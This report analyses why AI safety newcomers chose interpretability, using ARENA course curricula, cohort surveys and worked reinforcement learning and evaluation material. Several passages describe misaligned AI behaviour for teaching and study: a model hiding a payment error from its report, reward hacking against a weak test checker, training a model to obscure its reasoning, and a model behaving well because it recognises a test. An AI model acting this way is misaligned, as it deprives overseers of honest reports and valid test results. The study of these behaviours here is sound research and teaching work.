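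| Teachers' influence | Little change unless teachers promote the new subjects | Fall only after teachers change their minds | Large fall |
| Mentors and jobs | Little change in where people end up | Delayed fall, as employers and funders respond | Little change unless the new teachers can also offer places |

The first column needs the most care, because people motivated by importance may also respond to new exercises. To separate them from people who want convenience, a course could add excellent exercises on a subject that few students consider valuable for safety. Students looking for the easiest route would be tempted to pursue that subject, while those trying to reduce risk would do the exercises, perhaps enjoy them, and then work on something else.

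Changes in opinion also reach different people at different times. Redwood's leaders had begun to doubt interpretability by the end of 2022, but a student who applied to a bootcamp the following spring might not have known. If the share of newcomers choosing interpretability held steady in 2023, that would therefore be weak evidence against the importance explanation. By 2025, students could more easily have known, because Nanda, one of the field's best-known researchers, was saying publicly that its most ambitious goal hadn't worked out. But he also thought the expected value of joining might be no lower than before, because he had become more optimistic about modest, practical projects. A student who followed his views could therefore have lowered their hopes for the field and still joined it.

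The best test of teachers' influence would be a course that changed its staff but kept its material. ML4Good came close in August 2023, when the teacher who had steered many students towards interpretability was trying to stop doing so. If the next groups had shown less interest after similar classes, that would suggest the teacher had influenced the earlier ones. The test would also need records of students' interests before the first class, since those who arrived already wanting to do interpretability can't have got the idea there.

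Ease of entry should matter most for a week-long project, which leaves no time to recover from a bad start. Mentors and employers have more influence over what people do for the next year. A course could therefore completely change its students' final projects without changing where they eventually work, or the reverse.

Ease of entry, perceived importance and job openings may all change at once. If a course introduces exercises on evaluations in the same year that experts lose confidence in interpretability and companies start hiring evaluators, all three changes would predict that fewer newcomers choose interpretability, and we couldn't tell from the drop alone which was responsible. It would help to compare courses that added the exercises at different times, and to ask applicants before they start which area they consider most important and which they expect to work in. Applicants who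 gave different answers would be especially informative, because they didn't choose their area in the belief that it mattered most.

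## What did later courses teach about reinforcement learning and evaluations?

ARENA changed its curriculum several times between 2022 and 2026, so we can look at whether new exercises change what students choose. To do that, we need to know when students got each subject. ARENA students were already doing reinforcement learning in 2022, although a common impression is that ARENA began as an interpretability course and added it later. ARENA added evaluations in 2024.

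### When each subject arrived

Cody Rushing's *ARENA-work*, a collection of exercises from an online version of ARENA in late 2022, lists two classical reinforcement learning algorithms and a neural network that learned to balance a pole. When ARENA advertised its second run the following spring, it planned nine days on interpretability and six on reinforcement learning, including RLHF. It ended up teaching eight days of interpretability and seven of reinforcement learning.

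| Run of ARENA | Dates | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online course | October–December 2022 | SARSA, Q-learning and deep Q-learning | None listed |
| 2.0 | 22 May–30 June 2023 | Seven days, including PPO and RLHF | None |
| 3.0 | 8 January–2 February 2024 | Five days, including RLHF | None |
| 4.0 | 2 September–4 October 2024 | One week | First week on the subject |
| 5.0 | 28 April–30 May 2025 | One week, now before evaluations | One week |
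| 6.0 | 1 September–3 October 2025 | Some training of reasoning models | Agent exercises rebuilt with new software |
| 7.0 | 5 January–6 February 2026 | No major change | No major change |
| 8.0 | 25 May–26 June 2026 | RLVR | A unit on AI control |

McDougall and O'Rourke (2023) announced in *AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA)* that the third run would last four weeks instead of six. They gave interpretability and reinforcement learning five days each. The two subjects have had equal time ever since, although interpretability still has many more exercises.

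It is unclear who wrote the first reinforcement learning exercises. ARENA was still looking for people to help design them a few weeks before the 2023 course. *Reinforcement Learning* (Quarel, 2023) contains slides from talks at that course, which Quarel attended as both a student and a teaching assistant. The slides come with a note not to trust the ones on PPO, which Quarel prepared but did not use. Quarel later became ARENA's head teaching assistant and wrote the RLVR material for 2026.

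In its reports, ARENA justifies the reinforcement learning week by calling RLHF the dominant alignment method today. In autumn 2025, it tried out RLVR by having students do some training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The students generally liked it, and ARENA considered adding more.

Chloe Li and James Hindmarch designed the curriculum for the 2024 run, which introduced the evaluations week. ARENA said it added the week because evaluations had become a crucial field of AI safety and it knew of no high-quality teaching material on them. A year earlier, it had held back from teaching the subject, partly because it feared helping people build more capable AI.

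The first version of ARENA's evaluations week had bugs in its code and spent too much time on writing prompts by hand. ARENA decided to focus more on the software that runs evaluations and on tests of agents. In spring 2025, ARENA also moved the week to the end of the taught course, after reinforcement learning, and saw no substantial difference in how students engaged with either subject.

### Learning what an action is worth

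In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. The difficulty is that a good action may pay off only much later. Students first learn to handle this with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action in terms of the value of the next one:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, r is the immediate reward, and s′ is the state that follows. The last term is the value of the best action available there. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. (If chance affects the outcome, the right-hand side becomes an average over the possible outcomes.)

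Suppose an agent in a corridor earns 10 points for stepping through the exit and nothing for any other move, and γ is 0.9. The step through the exit is worth 10. The step before it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the one before that 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The agent can now find the exit by always choosing the action with the highest value.

An agent that doesn't know the corridor has to estimate these values by trial and error. In Q-learning, it keeps a table of guesses and moves each guess a little towards what the Bellman equation implies:

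new Q = old Q + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q)

Suppose the agent estimates the value of a step as 4 when it is really 9, and already has the correct value of 10 for the next step. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the new estimate is 4 + 0.1 × (9 − 4) = 4.5. After many visits, the estimate approaches 9.

SARSA differs from Q-learning only in using the value of the action the agent takes next, which isn't always the best one because agents make some random moves to explore. Rushing applied both algorithms to CliffWalking, a grid in which the shortest route runs along the edge of a cliff. Q-learning typically learns that route because it calculates values as if the agent will make the best move at every later step. SARSA usually learns a longer route away from the edge because its values reflect the random moves that sometimes send the agent off the cliff.

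A table doesn't work for CartPole, a game in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, because the four numbers that describe the state can take infinitely many values. These numbers are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the four numbers and outputs a value for each push. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation.

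The student has to add two things to make training stable. Consecutive moments of a game are very similar, so the program stores past moves and trains on a random sample of them. It also computes the right-hand side of the equation with an older copy of the network, because otherwise every update would shift the training target.

CartPole gives one point for each step that the pole stays up. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent can earn a discounted total of at most 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 points, even if it never drops the pole, so a student whose network predicts 400 knows that something is wrong.

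### PPO and its clipped objective

Students then build an agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The network in PPO outputs a probability for each action, and training changes these probabilities directly. This suits language models, which already output a probability for every token.

According to arena-in-12-weeks' *PPO and RLHF*, the agent first collects a rollout, a fixed batch of experience that includes the states, the actions it sampled, their probabilities at the time and the rewards. A second network, the critic, predicts how well the agent will do from each state. The advantage is how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

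Collecting experience takes time, so the program makes several updates from the same rollout. The risk is that it changes the agent too much on the evidence of one lucky batch. PPO limits this by maximising the average, over all the actions in the rollout, of

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. A common choice for ε is 0.2, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2.

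Suppose the agent pushed left with a probability of 0.5, the advantage was 2, and updates have since raised the probability to 0.7. Then ρ = 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4. The unclipped term is 1.4 × 2 = 2.8 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, so the objective, which is the smaller of the two, is 2.4. Raising the probability further, to 0.8 or 0.9, would leave the objective at 2.4.

If the advantage had been −2, the terms would be −2.8 and −2.4, and the minimum would be −2.8, so the clip would have no effect. The agent would have made a bad action more probable, and lowering that probability would still improve the objective. Students who use only the clipped term lose this correction, and their code will run without an error message.

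### From CartPole to a language model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, describes the same cycle for language models. The model writes completions to a set of prompts, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO updates the weights. The state is the text so far and an action is the next token, so GPT-2 Small has 50,257 possible actions, compared with two in CartPole.

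The reward model has learned from people's choices between pairs of replies, so it gives a high score to text that resembles what they preferred. Training against it for too long can produce strange text that scores well, so most versions of RLHF subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

reward = score − β × ln(probability under the new model / probability under the original model)

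Suppose β is 0.1 and a completion scores 3.0 but is now 20 times as probable as under the original model. The reward is then 3.0 − 0.1 × ln 20 ≈ 2.7. A larger β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour but leaves it less room to improve.

In RLVR, a program that checks the answer replaces the reward model. If the model being trained is asked for 17 × 24, it earns 1 point for a final answer of 408 and 0 for anything else, regardless of its reasoning. *What I Learned from RL and Agentic RL Interview Questions*, a set of study notes, describes the learned reward in RLHF as "flexible, but hackable". A checker avoids the reward model's errors, but a model can also exploit a weak checker. For example, if its code only has to pass three known tests, the model can write a program that prints the three expected outputs.

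A popular algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which needs no critic. The model tries the same problem several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25. The right answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, before a rescaling step that most versions include. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A student therefore has to find problems that a small model can solve some of the time.

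### Building an evaluation

In the evaluations week, students design a test, build it and run it on an existing model, without training anything. ARENA wants them to be able to test for both dangerous capabilities and misaligned tendencies, using multiple-choice questions and agents.

They begin with a threat model, an account of how an AI system could cause a particular harm. Suppose a company lets a language model handle its invoices. The model pays a supplier twice, detects the error, and leaves it out of its weekly report. The company loses some money and keeps trusting the reports.

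The student then turns this worry into a definition of what to measure. Concealment might mean that the model knows it made an error and leaves it out of a report that should mention it. This definition excludes a model that never noticed the error, which would be careless rather than deceptive. Many of the hard decisions come at this stage, such as whether a vague phrase like "some payments needed adjustment" counts as concealment.

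Next come the questions. The student writes a few by hand and has a language model produce several hundred more in the same style. One might describe the double payment and ask what the report should contain, with these options:

- the error and its cost
- only the payments that went through correctly
- a general remark that the week was busy

Generated questions need checking because some will be near-copies, some will have two defensible answers, and some will make the honest answer so obvious that any model would choose it. A second language model can grade the questions against a list of criteria, but the student should read a sample to check that the grades make sense. The program should also shuffle the answer options. If the honest answer always came first, a model that favored the first option would look honest.

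To run the test, students use Inspect, a free Python library from the UK AI Security Institute. An Inspect task combines a dataset, a solver that puts the questions to the model, and a scorer that grades the replies:

```
@task
def concealment():
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("questions.json"),
        solver=multiple_choice(),
        scorer=choice())
```

Students can run an Inspect evaluation on another model by changing the model's name, much as they can with TransformerLens for experiments on a model's internals. By autumn 2025, ARENA considered Inspect the industry standard and had rebuilt its agent exercises to use it.

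Suppose the model chooses a concealing answer to 60 of 300 questions, or 20%. If the questions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15.5% to 24.5%. Questions that a language model wrote from the same few examples are rarely independent, so the real uncertainty is greater. The student also needs a baseline, such as a model that picks at random, which would conceal the error two thirds of the time because two of the three options leave it out. A rate of 20% is well below that but would still be alarmingly high for an accountant.

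A model may also answer a question correctly but act differently when carrying out a task. In an agent task, the student gives the model tools to do a job. A program called scaffolding passes the model's commands to the tools, returns the results and determines when to stop. For the invoice example, the student could build a fake payment system, make one payment go through twice, and check whether the agent's report mentions the duplicate.

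Each run of an agent takes longer and costs more than a question, so students can do fewer runs. If the agent concealed the error in 4 of 20 runs, the rate would again be 20%, but the 95% confidence interval would widen to about 6% to 44%.

### How students find out whether they are right

A student who looks for induction heads in GPT-2 Small can compare the result with a published answer. Results in classical reinforcement learning are nearly as easy to check. The current version of CartPole stops a game after 500 steps, so an agent that regularly reaches 500 has learned to balance the pole. But the student may have to wait for the training to finish, and it is hard to tell from a low score whether the cause is a mistake in the code, a badly chosen learning rate or an unlucky random start.

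In RLHF, a rising reward shows that the training code works, but students have to read samples to tell whether the text has improved. RLVR gives clearer feedback because students can test the trained model on new problems with known answers.

Evaluations give students the least automatic feedback. A test can confirm that a student's code loads the questions and counts the replies correctly, but not that the questions measure concealment. If the agent in the invoice task doesn't mention the error, it may have hidden it, but it may also have failed to notice the second payment, or the fake payment system may have crashed. The student has to read the record of the run and decide which happened, and two careful students could disagree.

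According to ARENA, participants in the summer 2026 run often found the evaluation exercises less polished than earlier ones and got less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. Some asked for clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to use baselines and statistical significance. More polish and worked examples of bad evaluations would help with some of this, but much of the uncertainty comes with designing any new evaluation.

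The same participants estimated that learning the evaluations material on their own would have taken 1.3 weeks on average, compared with 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning. Evaluations were therefore easy to start, as students needed little mathematics and could soon produce a score, but they had more trouble judging whether the score meant anything.

### The expansion of 2026

Shortly after its seventh run ended in February 2026, ARENA completed what it called its biggest ever expansion. Its founder, Callum McDougall, wrote an entirely new chapter called Alignment Science. It has five sets of exercises, each meant to take a day or two:

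| Exercise set | Subject |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Why training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general |
| Science of misalignment | How to find out why a model did something that looks misaligned, such as whether it had a harmful aim or was confused |
| Interpreting reasoning models | How models that reason in writing arrive at their answers |
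| LLM psychology and thought anchors | The traits that models display, and the sentences in their reasoning that most influence what follows |
| Investigator agents | Using one AI agent to question and test another model for worrying behaviour |

Research on emergent misalignment quickly became teaching material. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) discussed a paper from February of that year in which researchers trained models on examples of insecure code. The models began to express harmful views on unrelated subjects, including sympathy for Nazism.

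In the last week of ARENA's spring 2025 course, a group that included Quarel reproduced and extended the finding and looked for ways to reverse it. Tennant, Timm and colleagues (2025) published the results that June in *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*. An exercise set on the same subject followed less than a year later.

By then the experiments also needed much less computing power. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, whereas earlier work had used 32 billion. Their models also gave coherent answers 99% of the time, up from 67%. A model with 0.5 billion parameters is only about four times the size of GPT-2 Small. Training all of its parameters takes about 8 gigabytes plus some working memory, which a free Colab processor can often provide. The researchers could also produce the effect by training a single very small set of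 added weights. In 2023, a beginner would have struggled to find a training experiment that needed so little computing power and had such an obvious connection to safety.

The expansion also brought three new units on interpretability:

- Linear probes, for which students reproduce two papers, including *The Geometry of Truth* by Marks and Tegmark, which found that true and false statements form clearly separate groups in a model's activations.
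- Activation oracles, which are language models that researchers train to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations.
- Attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features inside a model influenced each other, and finally the output, on a particular prompt.

Much of the new material still uses or extends interpretability. Three of the eight new sets belong to the interpretability chapter, and a fourth, on reasoning models, has "interpretability" in its title. *New ARENA material* recommends that students build a transformer before attempting any of the eight, and says that the introduction to mechanistic interpretability will be very useful for some of them. McDougall works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, which may have influenced his choice of topics. Students who take up emergent misalignment or reasoning models have moved on from tracing circuits in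 GPT-2 Small, but their work may still be close to studying what happens inside models.

If one of these students trains a small model to misbehave and then looks for the cause in its activations, the project could count as interpretability, alignment science or both. A fall in the number of interpretability projects after 2026 could therefore partly reflect the new labels.

The ARENA 8.0 timetable had no separate week for Alignment Science. The chapter's five sets would take five to ten days, so students could not have finished it without giving up much of another subject. Some students needed more than a day for a set. The evaluations week included Hindmarch's new unit on AI control, which participants liked.

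ARENA has covered only some of the topics it wanted to add in 2023. Three years later, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and scalable oversight were still among the topics its participants requested most often.

### Other bootcamps

There is little evidence that other bootcamps made similar changes on their own. Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford used ARENA's exercises in summer 2025 but did not list evaluations among its main topics, although ARENA had taught them since September 2024. The bootcamp lasted only two weeks, so its organisers had to leave out a good deal.

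Courses that take their exercises from ARENA can add the newer subjects without writing their own exercises. In autumn 2025, ARENA said it would do more to support these courses, which it calls satellites, and people who study alone. In 2026 it moved all its material to a new website. The old pages are still online, but ARENA no longer updates them, so courses that still teach from them will miss new material.

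## Did newcomers' choices change when the courses did?

From September 2024, ARENA students spent a week on evaluations exercises, as long as they spent on interpretability or reinforcement learning. If newcomers had been choosing interpretability mainly for its exercises, some should then have chosen other areas. Nobody has followed enough of them to test this properly. The closest substitute is a set of surveys ARENA gave its fifth to eighth cohorts between April 2025 and June 2026.

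### Favourite parts of the course

At the end of each run, ARENA asked the students to name their favourite part of the curriculum:

| Favourite part | 5.0, spring 2025 | 6.0, autumn 2025 | 7.0, early 2026 | 8.0, summer 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers and interpretability | 8 | 8 | 15 | 9 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 28 |
| Capstone project | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 20 |
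| Neural network fundamentals | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 13 |
| Evaluations | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| All students | 28 | 27 | 29 | 26 | 110 |

Interpretability got 36% of the votes for favourite part of the course, more than any other part, though it tied with the capstone in spring 2025 and finished one vote behind reinforcement learning that autumn. In June 2023, 14 of 16 capstone projects were on interpretability, but comparing the two figures doesn't show a decline, because one counts project topics and the other counts favourites. ARENA has published no tally of favourites from before it taught evaluations, so we can't tell whether the evaluations chapter drew votes away from interpretability.

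The fall from 15 votes to 9 in 2026 is not clear evidence of a decline. Interpretability's share dropped 17 percentage points, from 52% to 35%, but the groups were so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 43 points to a rise of 9. The share was also about 30% in both 2025 cohorts, so the seventh cohort may have been unusual. If all four cohorts had the same underlying tastes, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about one time in four.

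An effect of the new reinforcement learning exercises is just as hard to see. The subject rose from five votes to eight when ARENA introduced its full RLVR material in summer 2026, but it had received nine in autumn 2025, when students trained reasoning models only a little. Interpretability also gained new units in 2026 but got fewer votes. Several students found the interpretability week more intense than the rest of the course, so the extra material may even have made it less enjoyable.

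Some votes for the interpretability chapter may have been votes for its first part, in which students build a transformer. According to ARENA, one student in the eighth cohort called the transformer content "among the best of the entire material". In a comment on *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, an essay by a former participant and teaching assistant, another former student said that learning how transformers work, along with a few parts of the interpretability material, was significantly more important than everything else in the course. Someone could easily hold this view while planning to work on evaluations or reinforcement learning.

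### Evaluations were easy to learn but few students' favourite

ARENA also asked students to rate their competence in each subject out of ten, before and after the course, and to estimate how long they would have needed to reach the same level alone:

| Run | Interpretability, before and after | Reinforcement learning, before and after | Evaluations, before and after | Weeks alone: interpretability | Weeks alone: reinforcement learning | Weeks alone: evaluations |
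|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 3.4, 6.1 | 3.2, 6.4 | 3.9, 7.5 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 6.0 | 3.7, 6.1 | 3.2, 5.8 | 4.2, 7.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 7.0 | 3.7, 7.0 | 4.0, 7.0 | 4.5, 7.9 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 8.0 | 3.7, 6.4 | 3.0, 6.0 | 3.7, 7.3 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

(Some of these figures are slightly uncertain. In its report on the sixth run, ARENA also gives starting scores of 3.4 for interpretability and 3.9 for evaluations. Those match the fifth run's scores and are probably left over from the earlier report.)

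In all four runs, students thought evaluations would have taken them about half as long to learn as either of the other subjects. They also reported improving most in evaluations and finished the course most confident in that subject. Yet only nine of the 110 students chose evaluations as their favourite part.

It seems to have helped interpretability in 2022 and 2023 that beginners could easily and quickly check their results, which is much harder to do with an evaluation. Students' choices are a problem for the simplest version of the ease explanation, in which they prefer whatever takes the least time to learn, because they would then have chosen evaluations every time.

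The quality of the exercises may therefore explain some of the low vote. After the first evaluations week, in 2024, 12 of the 33 students filled in a feedback form. ARENA reported that they gave the week 4.9 out of 7 for enjoyment and 5.0 for usefulness, and that their most common complaint was bugs in the code. They particularly enjoyed deciding what harms to test for and testing agents for dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the subject wasn't the main problem. Students in summer 2026 still often found the exercises less polished than those of earlier weeks. But evaluations got only one vote from the autumn 2025 cohort, down from three, even though ARENA had rebuilt the agent exercises by then.

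Another possibility is that the material was too easy. ARENA wrote in 2024 that the week needed more content to challenge students. Two years later it cited the low estimate of 1.3 weeks as a sign that students could have learned much of the material on their own. People who have taken five weeks off to come to London may most enjoy what they couldn't have learned at home without a partner and a teaching assistant. If so, the votes partly measure how much the teaching helped, which favors difficult subjects.

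Students may also just find evaluations less absorbing. The survey can't separate these possibilities because students named only one favourite, so a subject that every student ranked second would have received no votes. Several students who criticised the evaluations week in 2026 said ARENA should keep it.

Polished exercises may also be a poor guide to the research that follows. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* argues that the course's exercises are small and self-contained, with a clear right answer and ready-made tests, whereas researchers have to decide what to try. The essay makes this criticism of ARENA in general, but it seems to apply least to the evaluations chapter, where students must define what they want to measure and judge whether they have measured it. Students liked that chapter the least of the three, though it may have given them the most realistic experience of research.

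In the table, the estimated time to learn interpretability on one's own fell from 3.2 weeks to 2.4 in summer 2026, which is hard to explain because the chapter had grown. The estimate for reinforcement learning rose, which would be surprising if better AI assistants had made studying alone faster. Some students had reached only about halfway through the interpretability material, so they may have been estimating the time needed to learn less of it.

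### Capstone projects after 2023

A count of capstone topics would be a better test than a vote on chapters, because a student must commit to one topic for several days. There seems to be no complete public list for the third to eighth runs, which 154 people attended, so we can't calculate a share to compare with the 14 of 16 in 2023. ARENA links to a few examples for applicants, and some students have published their own accounts.

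Three of these projects, each from a different run, covered quite different subjects. In autumn 2024, two students used a small Llama model to repeat earlier research on MELBO, a method of searching for steering vectors that strongly change a model's behaviour, without specifying the new behaviour in advance. This work counts as interpretability in ARENA's broad sense of the term. Another was the spring 2025 project on emergent misalignment.

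The third project was on reinforcement learning. In *ARENA 6.0 Capstone*, Baroni and Baker (2025) describe trying to train Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, to hide its reasoning. The model had to solve school mathematics problems while writing out steps that would lead other models to the wrong answer. A model that could do this would help researchers study whether people can trust what AI systems write about their own thinking.

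Baroni and Baker didn't reach their goal in the five days they had. The model repeatedly found ways to earn the reward without doing what they wanted, and it earned rewards too rarely to learn much from them. They noted that this was their first major exposure to reinforcement learning. Their account supports the idea that reinforcement learning is harder to use for a short project, even after a week of exercises. But they planned to continue despite the difficulty.

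The MELBO pair were more cautious. In *ARENA4.0 capstone hyperparameter tuning for MELBO*, they call themselves beginners and say they chose to repeat existing work because they needed a very tightly limited project. Practical constraints influenced the kind of project they chose, but they may have had other reasons for choosing this subject.

We can't tell from three projects how common each subject was. Students are more likely to publish a project that worked well or that they want to continue, and ARENA presumably shows applicants the ones it likes. But at least two of the three groups trained models, so some later students did use the new options.

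### Where the students went

When it advertised the seventh run, ARENA wrote that former students had become engineers at Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute, joined research fellowships at MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal, or started their own AI safety organisations. The three employers are all known for evaluating AI models, which hardly any students named as their favourite part of the course.

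This contrast is weak evidence, because ARENA gave no numbers and had good reason to mention employers that applicants would recognise. An employer's name doesn't show what someone works on, either. For example, the UK AI Security Institute also employs interpretability researchers, and two people from it, Joseph Bloom and Jordan Taylor, have spoken to ARENA students during the interpretability week.

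ARENA's reports do count jobs, but not by research area:

| Run | Students | Had a confirmed full-time AI safety post at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 33 | 4 |
| 5.0 | 28 | 8 |
| 6.0 | 27 | 4 |
| 7.0 | 29 | None reported; 4 were in hiring processes |
| 8.0 | 26 | 6 |

Most of the eight students with job offers in ARENA's fifth cohort, and all six in its eighth, had those offers before the course began, so their jobs aren't evidence of how the exercises affected their choices. In the eighth cohort, 18 of the 26 students said the course had changed their career goals at least partly, and four of them called the change significant. This would be valuable evidence if ARENA had also reported which areas they moved towards or away from.

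The people around the students may have affected their plans as much as the exercises did. Apollo Research works in the same building as the course, and students in the eighth cohort repeatedly said they learned most about the wider field over lunch and dinner. One especially valued finding out what other people considered important. Two students were in hiring processes as a direct result of being there.

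A student can enjoy interpretability most and still take a job in evaluations because it's available or seems more useful. One participant in summer 2026 asked ARENA whether it should put less emphasis on interpretability because of "shifting industry priorities". This is only one comment, but it is about jobs or the direction of the field rather than the exercises. Less than a year earlier, eight students in the sixth cohort thought the course was too short, and one of the main reasons they gave was that interpretability deserved two weeks.

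### Google DeepMind's change of direction

That student was right that priorities had shifted. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in early December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It would instead do whatever work with models seemed most likely to make advanced AI go well, even if that work no longer counted as mechanistic interpretability, and it called on other researchers to do the same.

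The team gave two main reasons. AI models had become capable enough for researchers to study worrying behaviour directly instead of practising on simple tasks. The team was also disappointed by how little progress ambitious interpretability had made, including in its own work. Newer models reason at length and use software tools, which makes their behaviour much harder to trace through individual parts. Researchers also still struggled with models that compensate for a missing part, as GPT-2 Small does in the *Bob* and *Alice* task.

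The team's work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024, had influenced the decision. At first the team judged the autoencoders by how accurately they could reconstruct a model's activations from only a few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how good a score would have to be for the method to be useful.

The team learned more once it tested the autoencoders on tasks. It had predicted that a probe built on autoencoder features would work better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar kinds of text, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. They were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model recognises whether it knows facts about a person, but the team decided this didn't justify the effort the field was putting into them.

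It now recommends that researchers choose a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a longer-term goal. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first. Its main example comes from Anthropic, which found a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it from the model's activations as it ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

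This simple subtraction didn't require understanding how the model recognised a test, and sparse autoencoders did no better. In a talk that week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said the field's attempts at near-complete understanding had been basically useless for this problem. He also called it a narrow idea to seek a full explanation of a model in order to be certain that it isn't deceiving anyone. Redwood had used a similar argument for full explanations to recruit newcomers in 2022. Nanda's material had introduced many beginners to the field, so his public move away from its original goal was hard to miss.

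Neither Nanda nor his team at Google DeepMind told newcomers to avoid interpretability. The team described full reverse-engineering as one of several bets and said it might still succeed with enough time. They thought interpretability researchers had useful skills, such as working with activations and testing explanations of odd behaviour, and should apply them to more urgent problems. A student who took this advice might investigate why a model had put a security flaw into some code, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as leaving interpretability.

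### Two changes at once

When the announcement came, ARENA had been teaching evaluations for over a year and was about to expand its curriculum. If fewer students chose interpretability in 2026, they could have been responding to new exercises or to the experts' lower expectations.

The timing offers a little evidence. Applications for the seventh run closed on 18 October 2025, about six weeks before the announcement. Those students had their interpretability week in January, with guest talks by Nanda, Callum McDougall and Arthur Conmy, all from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. They could easily have heard about the change, and 15 of the 29 chose interpretability as their favourite, the highest share of any cohort. Applicants for the eighth run, in February and March 2026, were the first who could have read the announcement before applying. Nine of the 26 chose interpretability.

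This order of events fits the idea that expert opinion affects who applies more than what students enjoy once they arrive. It also fits several other explanations. The eighth cohort had new exercises, a more crowded interpretability week and more doctoral students, and Nanda didn't speak to it. (His talks can't explain much by themselves, since he had also spoken to the two cohorts in 2025, when interpretability got only eight votes each time.)

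The exercises and the opinions also had a common source. McDougall, who wrote much of the 2026 expansion, works for the team that changed direction. The plans for the eighth run included material on pragmatic interpretability, and the new exercises on the science of misalignment cover a problem Nanda recommended in his talk. Because the experts had changed the exercises, even a clear fall in circuit-tracing projects after February 2026 would not show whether students had followed the exercises or the experts' opinions.

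### How well each explanation fits

If ease of entry were the main attraction, interpretability should have lost many students once other subjects had equally good exercises. Evaluations never had exercises that good, so their low vote doesn't refute the idea. Reinforcement learning is a fairer comparison. In 2023, students found its material much less well structured than interpretability's. By 2026, students particularly praised its teaching, and it came within a vote of interpretability. We think this is modest evidence that good teaching can make another subject about as popular as interpretability, at least while people are taking the course.

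Intellectual appeal fits the votes well, since interpretability stayed popular when students had alternatives and after a leading team had lowered its hopes. But a question about favourites mainly measures enjoyment, so it is biased towards this explanation. If ARENA had asked which subject mattered most for safety, evaluations might have received far more votes.

It is harder to tell whether people chose interpretability because they thought it was important. If they did, hearing good arguments against it should have led them to leave, but neither the votes nor the job figures show whether that happened. The list of employers is consistent with people going where there are jobs, but it is equally consistent with people thinking evaluations were important. Comparing the cohorts can't show whether teachers influenced the choice, because interpretability researchers from the same company taught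 or spoke in all four.

Larger numbers would solve only part of the problem, because the field would keep changing while ARENA collected the data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 35%, ARENA would need about 170 students before the change and 170 after it, or roughly six runs on each side.

The students also aren't typical newcomers, and about 20 of the 110 came to the course from AI safety research or fellowships. When an applicant does well afterwards, it is hard to tell whether ARENA helped or had picked someone who would have succeeded anyway. In the discussion under *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, an ARENA staff member wrote that an unpublished comparison had found a benefit for applicants close to the cut-off, but that benefit could have come from the prestige of getting in.

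The competence scores are also weak evidence because students rate themselves and their standards change. Some students in the sixth cohort said they had learned during the course how much they hadn't known at the start, so their first scores were too high and their improvement looked too small. ARENA asked the next two cohorts to look back at their first ratings. The seventh cohort was split about evenly between students who thought their ratings had been too high, too low and about right. In the eighth, most thought their ratings had been accurate, but a sizeable minority thought they had been too low.

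ARENA could learn much more with little extra effort. It already asks students at the start and end of each run whether AI safety is the right field for them. It could also ask which research area they intend to work in, and ask again a year later.

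## Did the concentration help or harm AI safety research?

Whether the concentration helped or harmed safety research depends on what the newcomers would have done otherwise. Nobody has measured that, so the evidence consists mostly of arguments and a few people's experiences. This is a separate question from why newcomers chose interpretability, because someone who picks it for its free exercises may still do excellent work in it, and months of careful thought beforehand don't guarantee results.

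### Talented people in the wrong place

Charbel-Raphaël (2023), the ML4Good teacher who counted the ARENA projects in 2023, makes the fullest case for harm in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He compared interpretability to a honeypot. He thought it was very good at attracting technical people to AI safety, but that they should then probably do something else unless they were unusually well suited to interpretability.

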